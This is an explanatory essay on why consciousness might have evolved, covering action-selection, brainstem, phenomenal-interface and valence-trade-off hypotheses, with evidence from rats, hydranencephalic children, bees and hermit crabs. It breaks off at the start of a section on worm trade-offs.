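# Why did consciousness evolve? Hypotheses about its function, from action selection and the global workspace to energy use

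## What does it mean to ask what consciousness is for?

In debates about its evolution, consciousness means having experiences. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like, for that creature, to taste salt or feel a burn. Humans are conscious in this sense, oak trees and sponges presumably are not, and researchers disagree about many of the animals in between, from fish to octopuses to insects. If some lineages acquired experience and others never did, biologists will want to know what it did for the animals that had it. Some researchers propose that it helped them choose actions, weigh one need against another, spread information through the brain or save energy, while others think it did nothing.

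Most laboratory work on consciousness has looked for the brain activity that accompanies experience in human adults and left aside the question of what consciousness is for. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, want to make that question central. Their paper introduces a theme issue of the biology journal *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, to which 28 scholars contributed. The editors let the contributors define consciousness for themselves, and their definitions differ, so some of their disagreement about its function arises because they mean different things by the word.

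### What a burn needs and what the pain adds

When a cook touches a hot stove, the hand jerks away before it hurts. This is a withdrawal reflex, in which signals run from the skin to the spinal cord and back out to the muscles that bend the limb. In uninjured people those muscles respond about 50 to 70 milliseconds after a painful stimulus to the skin, according to the review *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*. People whose spinal cord injury has abolished all voluntary movement below the damaged point lose this quick response but keep a slower one, with a delay of more than 100 milliseconds, so their spinal cord can still bend a leg even though it no longer passes on the brain's commands.

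Reflex and pain can also differ in strength. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* found that patients with fibromyalgia, a condition of chronic widespread pain, began to show reflexes at normal levels of stimulation but rated the pain higher than normal.

So the cook does not need to feel pain to pull the hand away, but the pain might help afterward. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, point out that the hand goes on hurting, which keeps it off the stove and makes the cook rest it while it heals. They also think that pain lets the cook learn from a single burn to avoid anything that hurts, including things the cook has never met before, whereas unconscious learning typically takes repetition and yields narrower associations. As support, they mention the rare people who feel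 no pain and who, they say, do not live long.

The injuries of people born unable to feel pain are weaker evidence than they seem that the feeling of pain protects the body. The condition usually arises because nerve fibres fail to develop or to transmit, so these people lack the damage signal as well as the feeling, and the missing signal alone could explain their injuries. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the signal reaches the brain but protective behaviour still fails because the person feels no pain.

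Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, turns this worry into a general test. For any function proposed for consciousness, a non-conscious mechanism could conceivably produce the same behaviour using the same amount of energy. A hypothesis about function therefore has to say what the conscious version does better. Taken literally, this test is stricter than the one biologists apply to other traits. An eye only had to work better than whatever the animal's actual rivals had, not better than every conceivable light detector. But many proposals fail even the weaker test, because they show only that a task is useful and that conscious animals perform it, which leaves open whether experience contributes to the performance.

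### Several things called consciousness

Most of this literature relies on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995). He called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and separated two things that the word covers. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, draws attention to Block's word for such content, "poised". The content must be disposed to enter into reasoning, action and speech should the occasion arise, even if it is not in use at the moment.

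The burnt hand involves both, because it hurts and the cook can also mention the burn, plan around it and reach for the cold tap.

The distinction matters to the question of function because it is easy to find a use for access and then credit it to experience. Block's example was blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet they guess correctly about what is there. They do not act on this information of their own accord, and some researchers concluded that the function of experience must be to let information guide action. Block replied that these patients lack both access and experience in the blind region, so the comparison cannot show which absence explains why they do not act on the information.

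It is unsettled whether experience and access ever occur separately in a real brain. Fitch and colleagues note that the distinction is conceptual and that both terms may refer to aspects of a single biological phenomenon, in which case experience and access might well share a function. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, suppose instead that access builds on experience and that experience can occur without it. The functions they list for experience include monitoring the surroundings quickly and attaching value to events so that an animal can compare them. A less familiar one is appreciating beauty in a mate, which may have shaped the dances of manakins and the bowers of bowerbirds. They suggest that access combines information from several senses for communication, planning and social coordination.

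Two further senses of the word should be kept apart from these. One is wakefulness, the condition that distinguishes an alert animal from one in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. An experiment that Newen and Montemayor describe shows how far wakefulness can vary independently of consciousness in the other senses. Researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke, then returned to their anaesthetised state as soon as the current stopped. While awake they reacted to painful and other stimuli but could not manage tasks that require focused attention. Newen and Montemayor see two kinds of experience here: a basic arousal whose function is to sound an alarm when the body is in danger, and a general alertness that lets an animal attend to one thing among several and so learn finer regularities. The monkeys could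 not describe their state, so the claim that it involved experience rests on their reactions.

The other is self-awareness. Wanting to leave a party is different from being aware that one wants to leave, and only that awareness allows a person to hold the wish back or weigh it against other wishes. According to Newen and Montemayor, the function of self-awareness is long-term planning that takes into account one's own and other people's beliefs and desires.

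The answer can depend on what "consciousness" means. The philosopher David Rosenthal, whom Newen and Montemayor discuss, accepts that being awake is useful, since a waking creature can feed itself and avoid harm, but he doubts that it makes much difference whether a particular thought or perception is conscious. LeDoux (2025) makes the answer's dependence on meaning explicit in his title, *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks*. Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, expect functions to differ even between individual experiences: seeing colour may help an animal to pick out objects, smelling may help it to detect toxins, and the feeling of mental effort may bear on when a person switches tasks.

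### Two senses of "function", and feathers

"Function", like "consciousness", has more than one meaning. It can mean what a part does now within a larger system, which philosophers call its causal role. It can also mean the effect for which natural selection spread or kept a trait, which is called its adaptive function. For kidneys the two coincide, since filtering toxins is both what they do and why animals have them.

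Feathers, which Fitch and colleagues chose as a relatively uncontroversial example, show that the reason a trait first evolved can differ from what it does now. Fossils of feathered dinosaurs show that feathers existed before powered flight, so they cannot have first evolved for flight. In living birds, down keeps in heat, other feathers shed water, coloured crests serve in courtship, and some feathers make sounds. Wing feathers are a special case, because their asymmetry and curvature generate lift and reduce turbulence, which is good evidence that selection shaped them for flying. Ostriches, whose ancestors flew, now use their wing feathers for display or to regulate temperature. The question of what feathers are for therefore has no single answer.

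The editors therefore recommend studying one component of consciousness at a time, for example by asking what the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state does in one kind of task. They compare this to research on flight, where a general theory that covers both bats and helicopters can include little beyond the laws of aerodynamics, whereas the study of feathers has been very productive. But feathers work only as part of a wing on a suitable body, and experience may likewise be useful only in a brain that can do something with it.

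Why consciousness evolved is harder to study than what it does now. Shepherd and Bayne quote the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who observes that proposed dates for its origin run from billions of years ago to a few thousand. They also think it plausible that evolution has put some old parts of the human brain to new uses, and they note that other researchers believe this happened as a rule. Experiments on living people can show what conscious perception does for them today, but may reveal nothing about why experience spread among animals that died out long before there were people.

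Shepherd and Bayne also object to a habit of asking what consciousness is *necessary* for. One capacity can enable another, make it quicker or more precise, or interfere with it, and they want researchers to chart all of these relations. Their approach fits how selection works, since a trait that slightly improves performance can spread even if animals without it manage the task.

### Tinbergen's four questions

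In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen argued that fully explaining any behaviour means answering four questions about it, namely how it works, what it is good for, how it arose in the history of the species, and how it develops in the individual. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues apply these questions to consciousness and find that researchers have dealt almost exclusively with how it works. The answers constrain one another. If experience depends on the neocortex, the layered outer sheet that only mammals have, then birds and fish lack it, and it cannot have evolved to solve a problem that early fish faced. If it depends on the brainstem, which all vertebrates share, it may be very old, and its original function is more likely to be something a fish needs.

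Adaptive value, the second of Tinbergen's questions, allows three broad answers in the case of consciousness.

Consciousness would be an *adaptation* if it spread or persisted because of something it did. Conscious animals would have had to leave more offspring than rivals that lacked consciousness, and to do so because they were conscious.

Consciousness would be a *by-product*, or spandrel, if it came along with another trait that selection favoured, as the redness of blood came with haemoglobin, which carries oxygen well. Some of a by-product's effects may turn out to be useful later, so consciousness could have a function now without any past selection for it.

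Consciousness would be an *effectless accompaniment* if brain processes caused it but it caused nothing itself. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. Selection acts on what animals do, so it could not favour or remove consciousness itself, only the brain processes that cause it.

### The proposals and the evidence they call for

Fitch and colleagues sort the hypotheses about function by when the benefit comes. On *prospective* accounts, experience prepares an animal for the future, chiefly through learning. The biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg tie experience to an open-ended form of associative learning. On *in-the-moment* accounts, consciousness helps an animal choose what to do now, as when it is thirsty, hungry and under threat at once but can act on only one of these. In *From chemistry to cognition*, Stibel (2026) proposes that consciousness settles competing bodily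 demands by making them comparable. On *retrospective* accounts, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett championed, consciousness combines recent events into a coherent present.

A hypothesis can belong to more than one group. For example, Fitch has proposed that the brain broadcasts a past decision and its outcome to all the circuits that helped to reach it, so that each can adjust according to its contribution and perform better in future decisions.

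Each proposal would need a different kind of evidence, and that evidence would have to bear on experience as well as on the useful task. A successful account of function may or may not also explain why anything is felt.

| Proposed function | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Choosing one action when several compete | Signs of experience in animals that face this problem, and worse choices when experience is absent but the senses still work |
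| Weighing unlike needs by how they feel | Trade-offs that shift flexibly with circumstances, and that break down when an animal still detects harm or reward but no longer feels it |
| Learning | Forms of learning that people achieve only with stimuli they consciously perceive, and a record of which species have them |
| Sharing information across the brain | Tasks that people can do with seen but not with unseen stimuli, and widespread brain activity that appears even when nobody asks them for a report |
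| Integrating information | Populations in which selection raises integration as tasks get harder, and independent grounds for linking integration to experience |
| Saving energy | Measurements of the energy the brain spends on the same task with and without experience |

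## Did consciousness evolve to help moving animals choose actions?

Several researchers think that experience evolved to help animals choose one action when their needs compete, a task known as action selection. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker has argued this at greatest length, starting from a problem that only moving animals have.

### Keeping the world still

An animal's own movements make what it senses harder to interpret. When an object shifts left across its field of view, the object may have moved, or the animal may have turned its eyes to the right. Pressing gently on the side of one eye, with the other closed, makes the room seem to jerk. Ordinary eye movements shift the image much further, yet the room seems to stay still because the brain compensates for movements it has commanded.

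Merker (2005), in *The liabilities of mobility*, pointed out that people are conscious of the outcome of such corrections but not of the corrections themselves. They experience a stable world in which they can act, but not the calculations that recover it from the signals of moving eyes and a jointed body, or the thousands of muscle movements that go into pursuing a goal. Merker inferred that consciousness arose to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions, since it contains what a decision needs and leaves out the rest.

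*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) goes on to explain that an animal needs more than a stable picture to make a decision. Food, shelter and mates are rarely in the same place, and each calls for different behaviour, so an animal has to rank its needs, pick a target and pick a movement. These choices depend on one another. For example, which of two berry bushes a bird should fly to depends on how hungry it is, which way it is already flying and how much energy it has left. Merker calls this three-way dependence the "selection triangle". A brain that works out needs, targets and movements together can save time and effort, but only if it represents them in a format that lets each constrain the others directly. Ethologists had already suggested that animals weigh different needs in a common currency, and Merker extends the idea to places and movements.

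Merker thinks vertebrate brains solved the problem by building a simulation that represents a body and the world around it in a single space, centered on a point behind the bridge of the nose. The animal's current needs bias what happens in this simulation, and in his view, being conscious means occupying it. People do seem to look out at the world from a place inside the head, and hunger or fear draws them toward some of the objects they see and away from others.

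Breathing is Merker's best example of how the selection triangle could determine what becomes conscious. People breathe without noticing as long as the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their blood stay within normal limits. Outside those limits they feel a panicky sense of suffocation. Merker suggests that breathing enters experience only then because it now bears on what to do next. The person may have to do something about the surroundings, such as clear an airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

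### Animals and children without a cortex

Most neuroscientists link experience to the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, working with the thalamus. Merker locates its basic form lower down, in the upper brainstem, and regards the cortex as a later addition that supplies richer things to be conscious of. He argues that none of the nerves that drive muscles starts above the midbrain, so whatever the forebrain contributes to behaviour must pass through the narrow junction just above the midbrain. The superior colliculus, which combines maps of sight, sound and touch and helps to select targets, is close to that junction. So is the periaqueductal grey, which helps to produce defensive, sexual and other emotional behaviour. Merker thinks this region turns the cortex's many simultaneous processes into one action after another.

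Some of his evidence comes from 750 epilepsy operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reported on in 1954. They removed parts of the cortex while the patient, under local anaesthetic only, went on talking to them. Removing even large areas never interrupted consciousness. They also set off many kinds of seizure by stimulating the cortex, but never the full electrical pattern of absence epilepsy, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on as before. They concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness lay in the upper brainstem.

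But these patients always kept a good deal of cortex, and adults who suffer massive damage to both hemispheres usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives heavy input from the cortex. Experiments on cats in the 1960s support this claim. When the physiologist James Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere, the cats stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of their visual field. After he also removed the superior colliculus on the other side, they could again turn toward moving objects in that half, although later work found that they could not tell patterns apart. The first operation had caused part of the apparent blindness by upsetting the balance of a midbrain mechanism.

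Rats whose entire cortex has been removed can still stand, climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves. They can mate, and females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups, though with some deficiencies. A casual observer would not distinguish them from intact rats in an ordinary cage, and they do as well on a number of learning tests. Cats that lose their cortex in infancy can learn to use sight to choose the correct arm of a maze.

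Merker's most disputed evidence concerns children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of their cerebral hemispheres, often after a stroke in the womb. Doctors routinely classify these children as vegetative. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of them in favourable conditions and judged all four conscious. Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their messages and kept about 1,200 with informative observations. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were aged ten months to five years, and recorded four hours of video. He saw children smile and laugh, fuss and arch their backs, respond differently to familiar people, and prefer particular toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked a switch to start a toy.

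Merker gives a good reason to doubt that surviving scraps of cortex explain this behaviour. These children often keep some visual cortex and rarely any auditory cortex, yet they generally hear better than they see. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who smiled in the ordinary human way. Her brain, examined after her death, had no nervous tissue above the thalamus, so surviving cortex cannot explain her smile.

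But a smile may not express a feeling, and the commentaries published with Merker's article concentrated on this point. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepted that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but thought that experience requires the thalamus and cortex. Doesburg and Ward (2007) thought Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness were vague and led to contradictory verdicts about who or what is conscious. Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, welcomed the search for shared functions instead of a shared cortex, but thought that consciousness appeared with complex interactions like those between thalamus and cortex. Francisco Aboitiz and two colleagues conceded that the midbrain supports a primitive alertness. They noted that its visual cells respond mainly to things that move, appear or vanish,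 and they found it hard to imagine a conscious process with no identifiable objects in it.

Morin (2007) objected in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* that Merker's definition leaves out self-reflection, so finding consciousness without a cortex is not very surprising. The objection matters less for the question of why experience evolved, since a creature could feel pain without reflecting on it.

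Families take a different view from many of the critics. When the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini replied to Merker, a woman who had raised a child with hydranencephaly to the age of four wrote to say that he had ignored reality. He published her letter on his blog as *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*. Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 primary caregivers about the children's behaviour, and described the answers as only indirectly informative about consciousness. Caregivers know these children far better than a visiting doctor does, but they are also the people most likely to read feeling into a smile. The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem hypothesis as a minority view. Most researchers think the upper brainstem must work for experience to occur elsewhere in the brain, but the review concludes that current evidence does not exclude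 Merker's position.

Knowing whether rats without a cortex have experiences would not settle the function of experience. If they do, a brainstem can support both experience and competent behaviour, but the experience might not contribute to the behaviour. If they do not, an animal can feed, play, mate and rear young without experience, which would count heavily against Merker's account of what experience is for.

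Merker also makes a prediction that researchers can test in healthy people. If the midbrain determines what enters awareness, one conscious content should never replace another without activity in the superior colliculus, even when the eyes stay still. He cites a 2006 brain-imaging study in which volunteers kept their eyes fixed while seeing and hearing the same stimuli repeatedly. They experienced an illusion on only some trials, and activity in the colliculus accompanied it. That fits the prediction, although the colliculus could have been responding to a change that had already happened in the cortex.

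### The bee's problem

*Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) restates Merker's idea so that it no longer depends on vertebrate anatomy. Its main example is a foraging honeybee. She has to choose between nectar and pollen, use energy to fly, decide when to go home, and avoid predators and obstacles. A flower's value to her depends on her own hunger and on what the colony lacks. The trip is rewarded only when she gets back to the hive, so she has to do many things correctly first. Each move also changes her location and remaining energy, and so what she can do next.

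Klein and Barron model this as a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives some reward and arrives in a new situation, and the odds of what comes next depend only on its present situation and the action it picks. "Multi-objective" means that the reward is a list of quantities, such as nectar, pollen and safety. "Nonlinear" means that the agent's overall success is not simply a weighted sum of those quantities. Such problems are very hard to solve, and a computer may be unable to solve some of them exactly in a reasonable time.

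Computer scientists who study learning from reward use the term Q-value for the total future reward an agent can expect from taking an action in a given situation. For the bee, each Q-value is a vector, with one number for each objective. Her brain has to estimate these vectors for the available actions, compare them to choose an action, and then revise the estimates based on what happens.

An invented illustration shows why a weighted sum can fail. Suppose an animal has three options and scores each for energy and safety.

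| Option | Energy | Safety | Worse-met need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed on poor grass near cover | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feed on rich grass in the open | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in the burrow | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose also that the animal's overall score is the lower of its two scores, because starving and being eaten are equally fatal. It should then choose the poor grass, where the lower score is 4 instead of 1.

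If energy has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and safety has the remaining 1 − *w*, the poor grass scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4. The rich grass scores 9*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*, and the burrow scores *w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*. The last two scores always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. An animal that follows the highest score therefore never chooses the poor grass, even if the weight on energy rises as the animal gets hungrier.

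The example rules out a weighted sum of the scores but not a single scale, since the smaller of the two scores is itself a single number on which to compare options. The example also assumes that one bad outcome does lasting harm. An animal that could safely alternate between the rich grass and the burrow would average 5 on both needs, which is better than it would do on the poor grass.

Choosing is harder when an animal makes several choices in a row. Suppose the scores add up over a day and the animal has 8 for energy and 0 for safety so far. The burrow would bring it to 9 and 9, and the poor grass to 12 and 4, so it should go to the burrow. If it had 0 for energy and 8 for safety, it should go to the rich grass. The best next action depends on how well the animal has already met each need, so its brain has to combine information about its body with what it perceives.

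Phenomenal interface theory covers only the first of the bee's tasks, estimating the value vectors. Klein and Barron define the "phenomenal interface" as whatever turns sensory signals, bodily states and remembered values into a common format that a brain can use to estimate these vectors. They do not specify how the animal then chooses. It may follow a rule of thumb, such as carrying on unless there is a strong reason to switch, and the rule may vary with species or mood. On this theory, experience presents the animal with options that already have a value for it, and the animal selects an action afterwards.

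### How an insect brain could do it

Klein and Barron assign this work to the only two regions of the insect brain that combine several senses. The central complex keeps the animal on course. When a fly turns, its brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict how the view will change and subtracts the predicted change from what the fly sees. The central complex also tracks the insect's heading relative to a landmark, even for a while after the landmark disappears, and helps the insect remember the paths it has travelled. Klein and Barron think that correcting for its own movement gives an animal a point of view, so the insect perceives the world from where it is, even if it has no concept of itself.

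In the mushroom bodies, insects learn which things are good or bad for them. Nerve cells that release chemicals such as dopamine signal to the mushroom bodies when something good or bad has happened. Flies are attracted to food smells, and learn about food, only when they are hungry. What the mushroom bodies have learned about an object influences whether the central complex steers the insect toward it or away from it. Computer models also suggest that connections within the mushroom bodies could let a bee learn a long series of actions that is rewarded only at the end.

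An insect therefore has a point of view and finds things attractive or aversive according to its own needs and history. Klein and Barron regard these as the basic features of subjective experience, and so take them as evidence that the interface is where experience arises. They also think the interface explains how consciousness could become richer. A lineage that gains a new sense organ or pair of limbs does not have to solve the problem of control from scratch. In mammals, the cortex could feed its predictions into an interface that already existed.

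Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes an earlier version of the argument as a kind of argument from analogy backed by a theory. If Merker's midbrain mechanisms are enough for experience in vertebrates, and the central complex does the same job in insects, it should be enough in insects too. The conclusion is only as secure as Merker's claim about vertebrates. Merker himself emphasised that an insect's brain does not necessarily command the body as a vertebrate's does. An ant's body can survive without its brain and, with suitable stimulation, still perform many complex behaviours, though without regard to distant surroundings.

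### Why not a worm or a robot vacuum cleaner?

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also adjusts its behaviour to its needs. It responds less to signs of food when it is full, and its various drives inhibit one another. Klein and Barron still exclude it, because these drives work largely in parallel and the worm does not convert them into a common format. They think weighing drives this way amounts to taking a weighted sum, which cannot solve problems like the bee's.

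This last step needs more support. Competition through inhibition can produce an all-or-nothing outcome that no weighted sum would give, but insects and vertebrates both seem to make their final choice this way. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) reviewed models in which the evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. These models use the evidence better when the options inhibit one another than when they race without inhibition. The difference between bee and worm would therefore have to lie in what happens before the competition.

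Klein and Barron consider it too loose to say that room-cleaning robots and bees both move about, locate themselves and map their surroundings. For them, what matters is whether the robot solves the problem as a brain does, through a transformation they call π. Computer programs that learn from reward could solve the same kind of problem, but Klein and Barron note that most pass signals in only one direction and seem far less efficient than brains with looping connections. They leave open whether a machine could ever implement π.

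Klein and Barron also say that nobody yet knows what π is, which makes the boundary difficult to apply. A biologist can check whether a worm brings its drives into a common format, but cannot check whether that format is of the right kind without knowing π. Klein and Barron rely on their judgement that a bee resembles a human in the relevant way and a robot does not.

### Carrying a hot dish

Other researchers propose more specific functions for experience in controlling action. Suppose a cook carrying a scalding dish to the table wants both to drop it and to hold on.

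According to a theory the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella proposed in 2005, the cook feels the heat and the urge to let go because two systems are trying to command the same muscles. Morsella starts from the "integration consensus", his name for the widely shared idea that conscious states bring together brain processes that would otherwise work independently. But he notes that the brain also integrates a great deal without experience. When a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy, the audience's brains have merged conflicting sights and sounds without anyone feeling the conflict. The pupils and the gut also adjust unnoticed. Morsella concludes that experience is needed only when systems that command the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will, have to influence one another.

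This would explain why people feel the strain of holding their breath but don't feel digestion, and it fits Merker's example of suffocation. It is less clear why people are conscious of a sunset, which doesn't put any muscles in conflict. Even when people do feel a conflict, the feeling may not help to settle it.

In *What is Consciousness For?*, Pierson and Trout (2005) propose that consciousness evolved to make volitional movement possible. They think an animal exercises its will by keeping its attention on something for longer than its brain otherwise would. Deliberate attention is slow, tiring and less reliable than automatic attention, but it lets an animal override a habit that does not suit the situation. They also ask why natural selection would make animals suffer pain if the animals could respond to it only automatically.

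Like Lacalli, they ask whether consciousness itself contributes to any proposed function or the nervous system performs it alone. But their own proposal meets that test only by assuming free will in a strong sense, in which a choice is neither determined by prior causes nor random. They say that nobody knows how such choices could affect the brain. They also argue that a program, even one that learns, can adapt only to conditions for which someone has programmed it. Learning programs have since found solutions that their designers did not foresee, so flexibility alone does not seem to require this kind of free will.

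Fitch's proposed broadcast would help the cook only after the action. Many groups of cells in the cook's brain produce different possible actions, but the body carries out only one. Once the dish is safely on the table, the circuits that promoted holding on should grow stronger and those that promoted letting go should not. But each circuit has only local information, so it cannot detect whether the body took the action it promoted. A brain-wide signal that marks the action taken would solve this problem. The body takes only one such action at a time, and for Fitch this explains why people have a single stream of experience although their brains do many things at once.

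In *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection*, the computer scientist Bryson (2012) likewise thinks conscious attention serves learning more than the immediate choice. Attention takes time, and an animal that hesitates may lose a meal or a mate. She thinks animals accept this delay when they are unsure what to do, and use the time to search for a better option.

Bryson's evidence comes partly from a 1996 experiment by Peter Rapp and colleagues on rhesus macaques. The monkeys had learned which item in each of several pairs earned a reward, and the pairs together formed a ranking. Monkeys usually take longer to choose between items close together in such a ranking. Old monkeys chose equally quickly whatever the pair and were as accurate as young ones. But when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, the young monkeys learned the new pattern and the old ones did not. Bryson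 suggests that the old monkeys no longer noticed better options because they had stopped hesitating. However, old brains differ from young ones in many other ways, and she says researchers have yet to establish that this hesitation coincides with conscious attention.

The proposals make different predictions. If Morsella is right, people should struggle to reconcile opposing urges to move when they are not conscious of those urges. If Fitch is right, people should be able to perform an unfamiliar action without consciously experiencing it, but should learn little from its outcome. If Pierson and Trout are right, every conscious animal, however simple, should be able to override at least some of its automatic behaviour.

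### From controlling action to feeling something

All of these accounts describe a problem that animals do have to solve, but it is harder to explain why solving it would make them conscious. Fitch, for example, thinks that representing alternatives and picking one is not enough for consciousness, and that feeling also depends on particular properties of living cells. If he is right, the need to assign credit explains why a brain would broadcast its choices, but not why the broadcast is felt.

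Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. They do not claim to derive experience from a kind of computation, because they think that would require solving the hard problem of why brain processes are accompanied by experience at all. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes were involved in inheritance and explained why certain traits are inherited together, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carry hereditary information.

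The comparison is a fair defence of starting from an assumption, but Morgan could count his flies' offspring and check whether traits were inherited together as often as he expected. Nobody has an equally direct way to find out whether a bee feels anything. The theory can yield testable claims about how insects steer and learn, but those claims could all be true of an insect that feels nothing.

Some evidence also suggests that choosing between behaviours does not require conscious experience. *Direct Approach or Detour* presents a simulated network that chooses between heading straight for a goal and going around an obstacle. The network lacks the looping connections on which consciousness seems to depend. The paper also notes that signals can travel from the eye through the superior colliculus to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and that researchers generally think this route lets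 people with blindsight respond to things they deny seeing.

This is a difficulty for Merker's account, which centres on the superior colliculus. He could reply that damage to the visual cortex also disturbs the colliculus, as it did in Sprague's cats, or that these people have a faint experience they cannot report. Both replies are hard to check without an independent sign of experience.

If Klein and Barron are nevertheless right about which animals are conscious, their theory would explain why natural selection favoured the interface, which let animals cope with many needs at once. It would also explain why selection favoured experience if experience and the interface's activity are the same thing, because selection for one would be selection for the other. But if the interface produces experience as a further effect that does nothing for the animal, experience is a by-product of the machinery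 that controls action.

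## Why would an animal need feelings to decide?

Klein and Barron's bee needs a common format for comparing nectar, safety and fuel. An older proposal is that this format is how good or bad things feel, which psychologists call valence. On this view, a thirsty animal that must cross a cold place to drink finds the cold unpleasant and the water pleasant, and it gives up when the unpleasantness outweighs the pleasure.

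### Cold rats and sweet water

The physiologist Michel Cabanac developed this idea through experiments on rats in the 1980s and 1990s, reviewed in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025). When rats had to go through a cold tunnel to reach their food, they ate larger but less frequent meals. Balasko and Cabanac later deprived rats of water and varied the temperature of the tunnel that led to a drink and the amount of saccharin in the drink. Each increase in warmth or sweetness made the rats drink a little more. From these results, the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination of warmth and sweetness.

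The evidence for weighing is that this pattern is smooth. In much earlier studies, rats had seemed to lose all interest in food once electric shocks reached a certain strength, which an animal can do without comparing anything. Cabanac also pointed out that rats never seem to get their fill of certain kinds of electrical brain stimulation, whereas food stops being rewarding once a rat is full. The stimulation therefore seems to produce a signal of reward in general, as a common currency requires. He and others later found similar trade-offs in iguanas, goldfish and trout.

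Cabanac concluded that the rats compared cold and sweetness on a common scale of pleasure. But they would drink the same amounts if their brains made the comparison without any feeling, so the experiments are much stronger evidence that a common scale exists than that the rats feel it.

### The price of a shell

Later researchers used trade-offs to find out whether crabs and insects might feel pain. A reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. If an animal puts up with more harm when it has more to lose by escaping, its response must involve more than a reflex.

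Hermit crabs suit this test because they live in empty snail shells and hardly ever abandon one unless they have another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which Elwood's group gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one experiment, some crabs lived in flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others in top shells. The shocks came every two seconds, each stronger than the last. Crabs in periwinkle shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in top shells at 14.99 volts. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (Elwood, 2025) reports that the crabs also flinched before they left, and that the voltage that first made them flinch did not depend on the shell, so flinching looks like a reflex and leaving looks like a decision.

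Elwood and Appel then gave crabs ten shocks of only 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Few crabs left their shells, but more left the less popular ones. The experimenters offered a new shell to those that stayed. These crabs approached it sooner, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shocks. In a follow-up experiment, shocked crabs still inspected a new shell less thoroughly a day later, long after any reflex would have ended.

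A third experiment on hermit crabs fits the idea of a single scale less neatly. The shocks rose by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when it had no added smell. But the crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three conditions. If the predator's smell had simply counted against leaving on the same scale as the shocks, the crabs should have held out for stronger shocks. The smell may instead have stopped some crabs from leaving at all, as if fear of the predator had blocked the urge to escape. The experiment may also have been too small to show a difference in voltage.

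Shore crabs hide from bright light. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, tested 60 of them in six groups of ten. Each crab had 20 two-minute trials in a tank with a dark shelter at one end. The light outside was either bright or dim, and entering the shelter brought a 12-volt shock, a 6-volt shock or no shock. By the last five trials, crabs entered less often when the shock was stronger and more often when the light was bright. They had to remember earlier shocks to decide this way, because they chose before the next one came. However, crabs in dim light used the shelter less over time even if they had never been shocked there, perhaps because an experimenter had picked them out of it after each trial.

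Bumblebees also seem to rely on memory. In an experiment that Brown and Birch describe, bees chose between feeders at room temperature and feeders on an unpleasantly hot surface. Almost every bee avoided the heat when all the feeders offered equally sweet sugar water, but most accepted it when the hot feeders were much sweeter. The researchers later emptied the feeders and tested ten bees, a small sample, which still landed in the same pattern.

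Animals do not always seem to weigh one feeling against another. Barr and Elwood mention chickens given an ankle-joint injection that mimics gout. Such birds normally limp, sit and stand on one leg, but after 16 hours without food, they fed for a long time and showed almost no sign of pain. Hunger seems to have suppressed the pain, so the birds may have had no pain to weigh against it.

### Why a worm's trade-off counts for less

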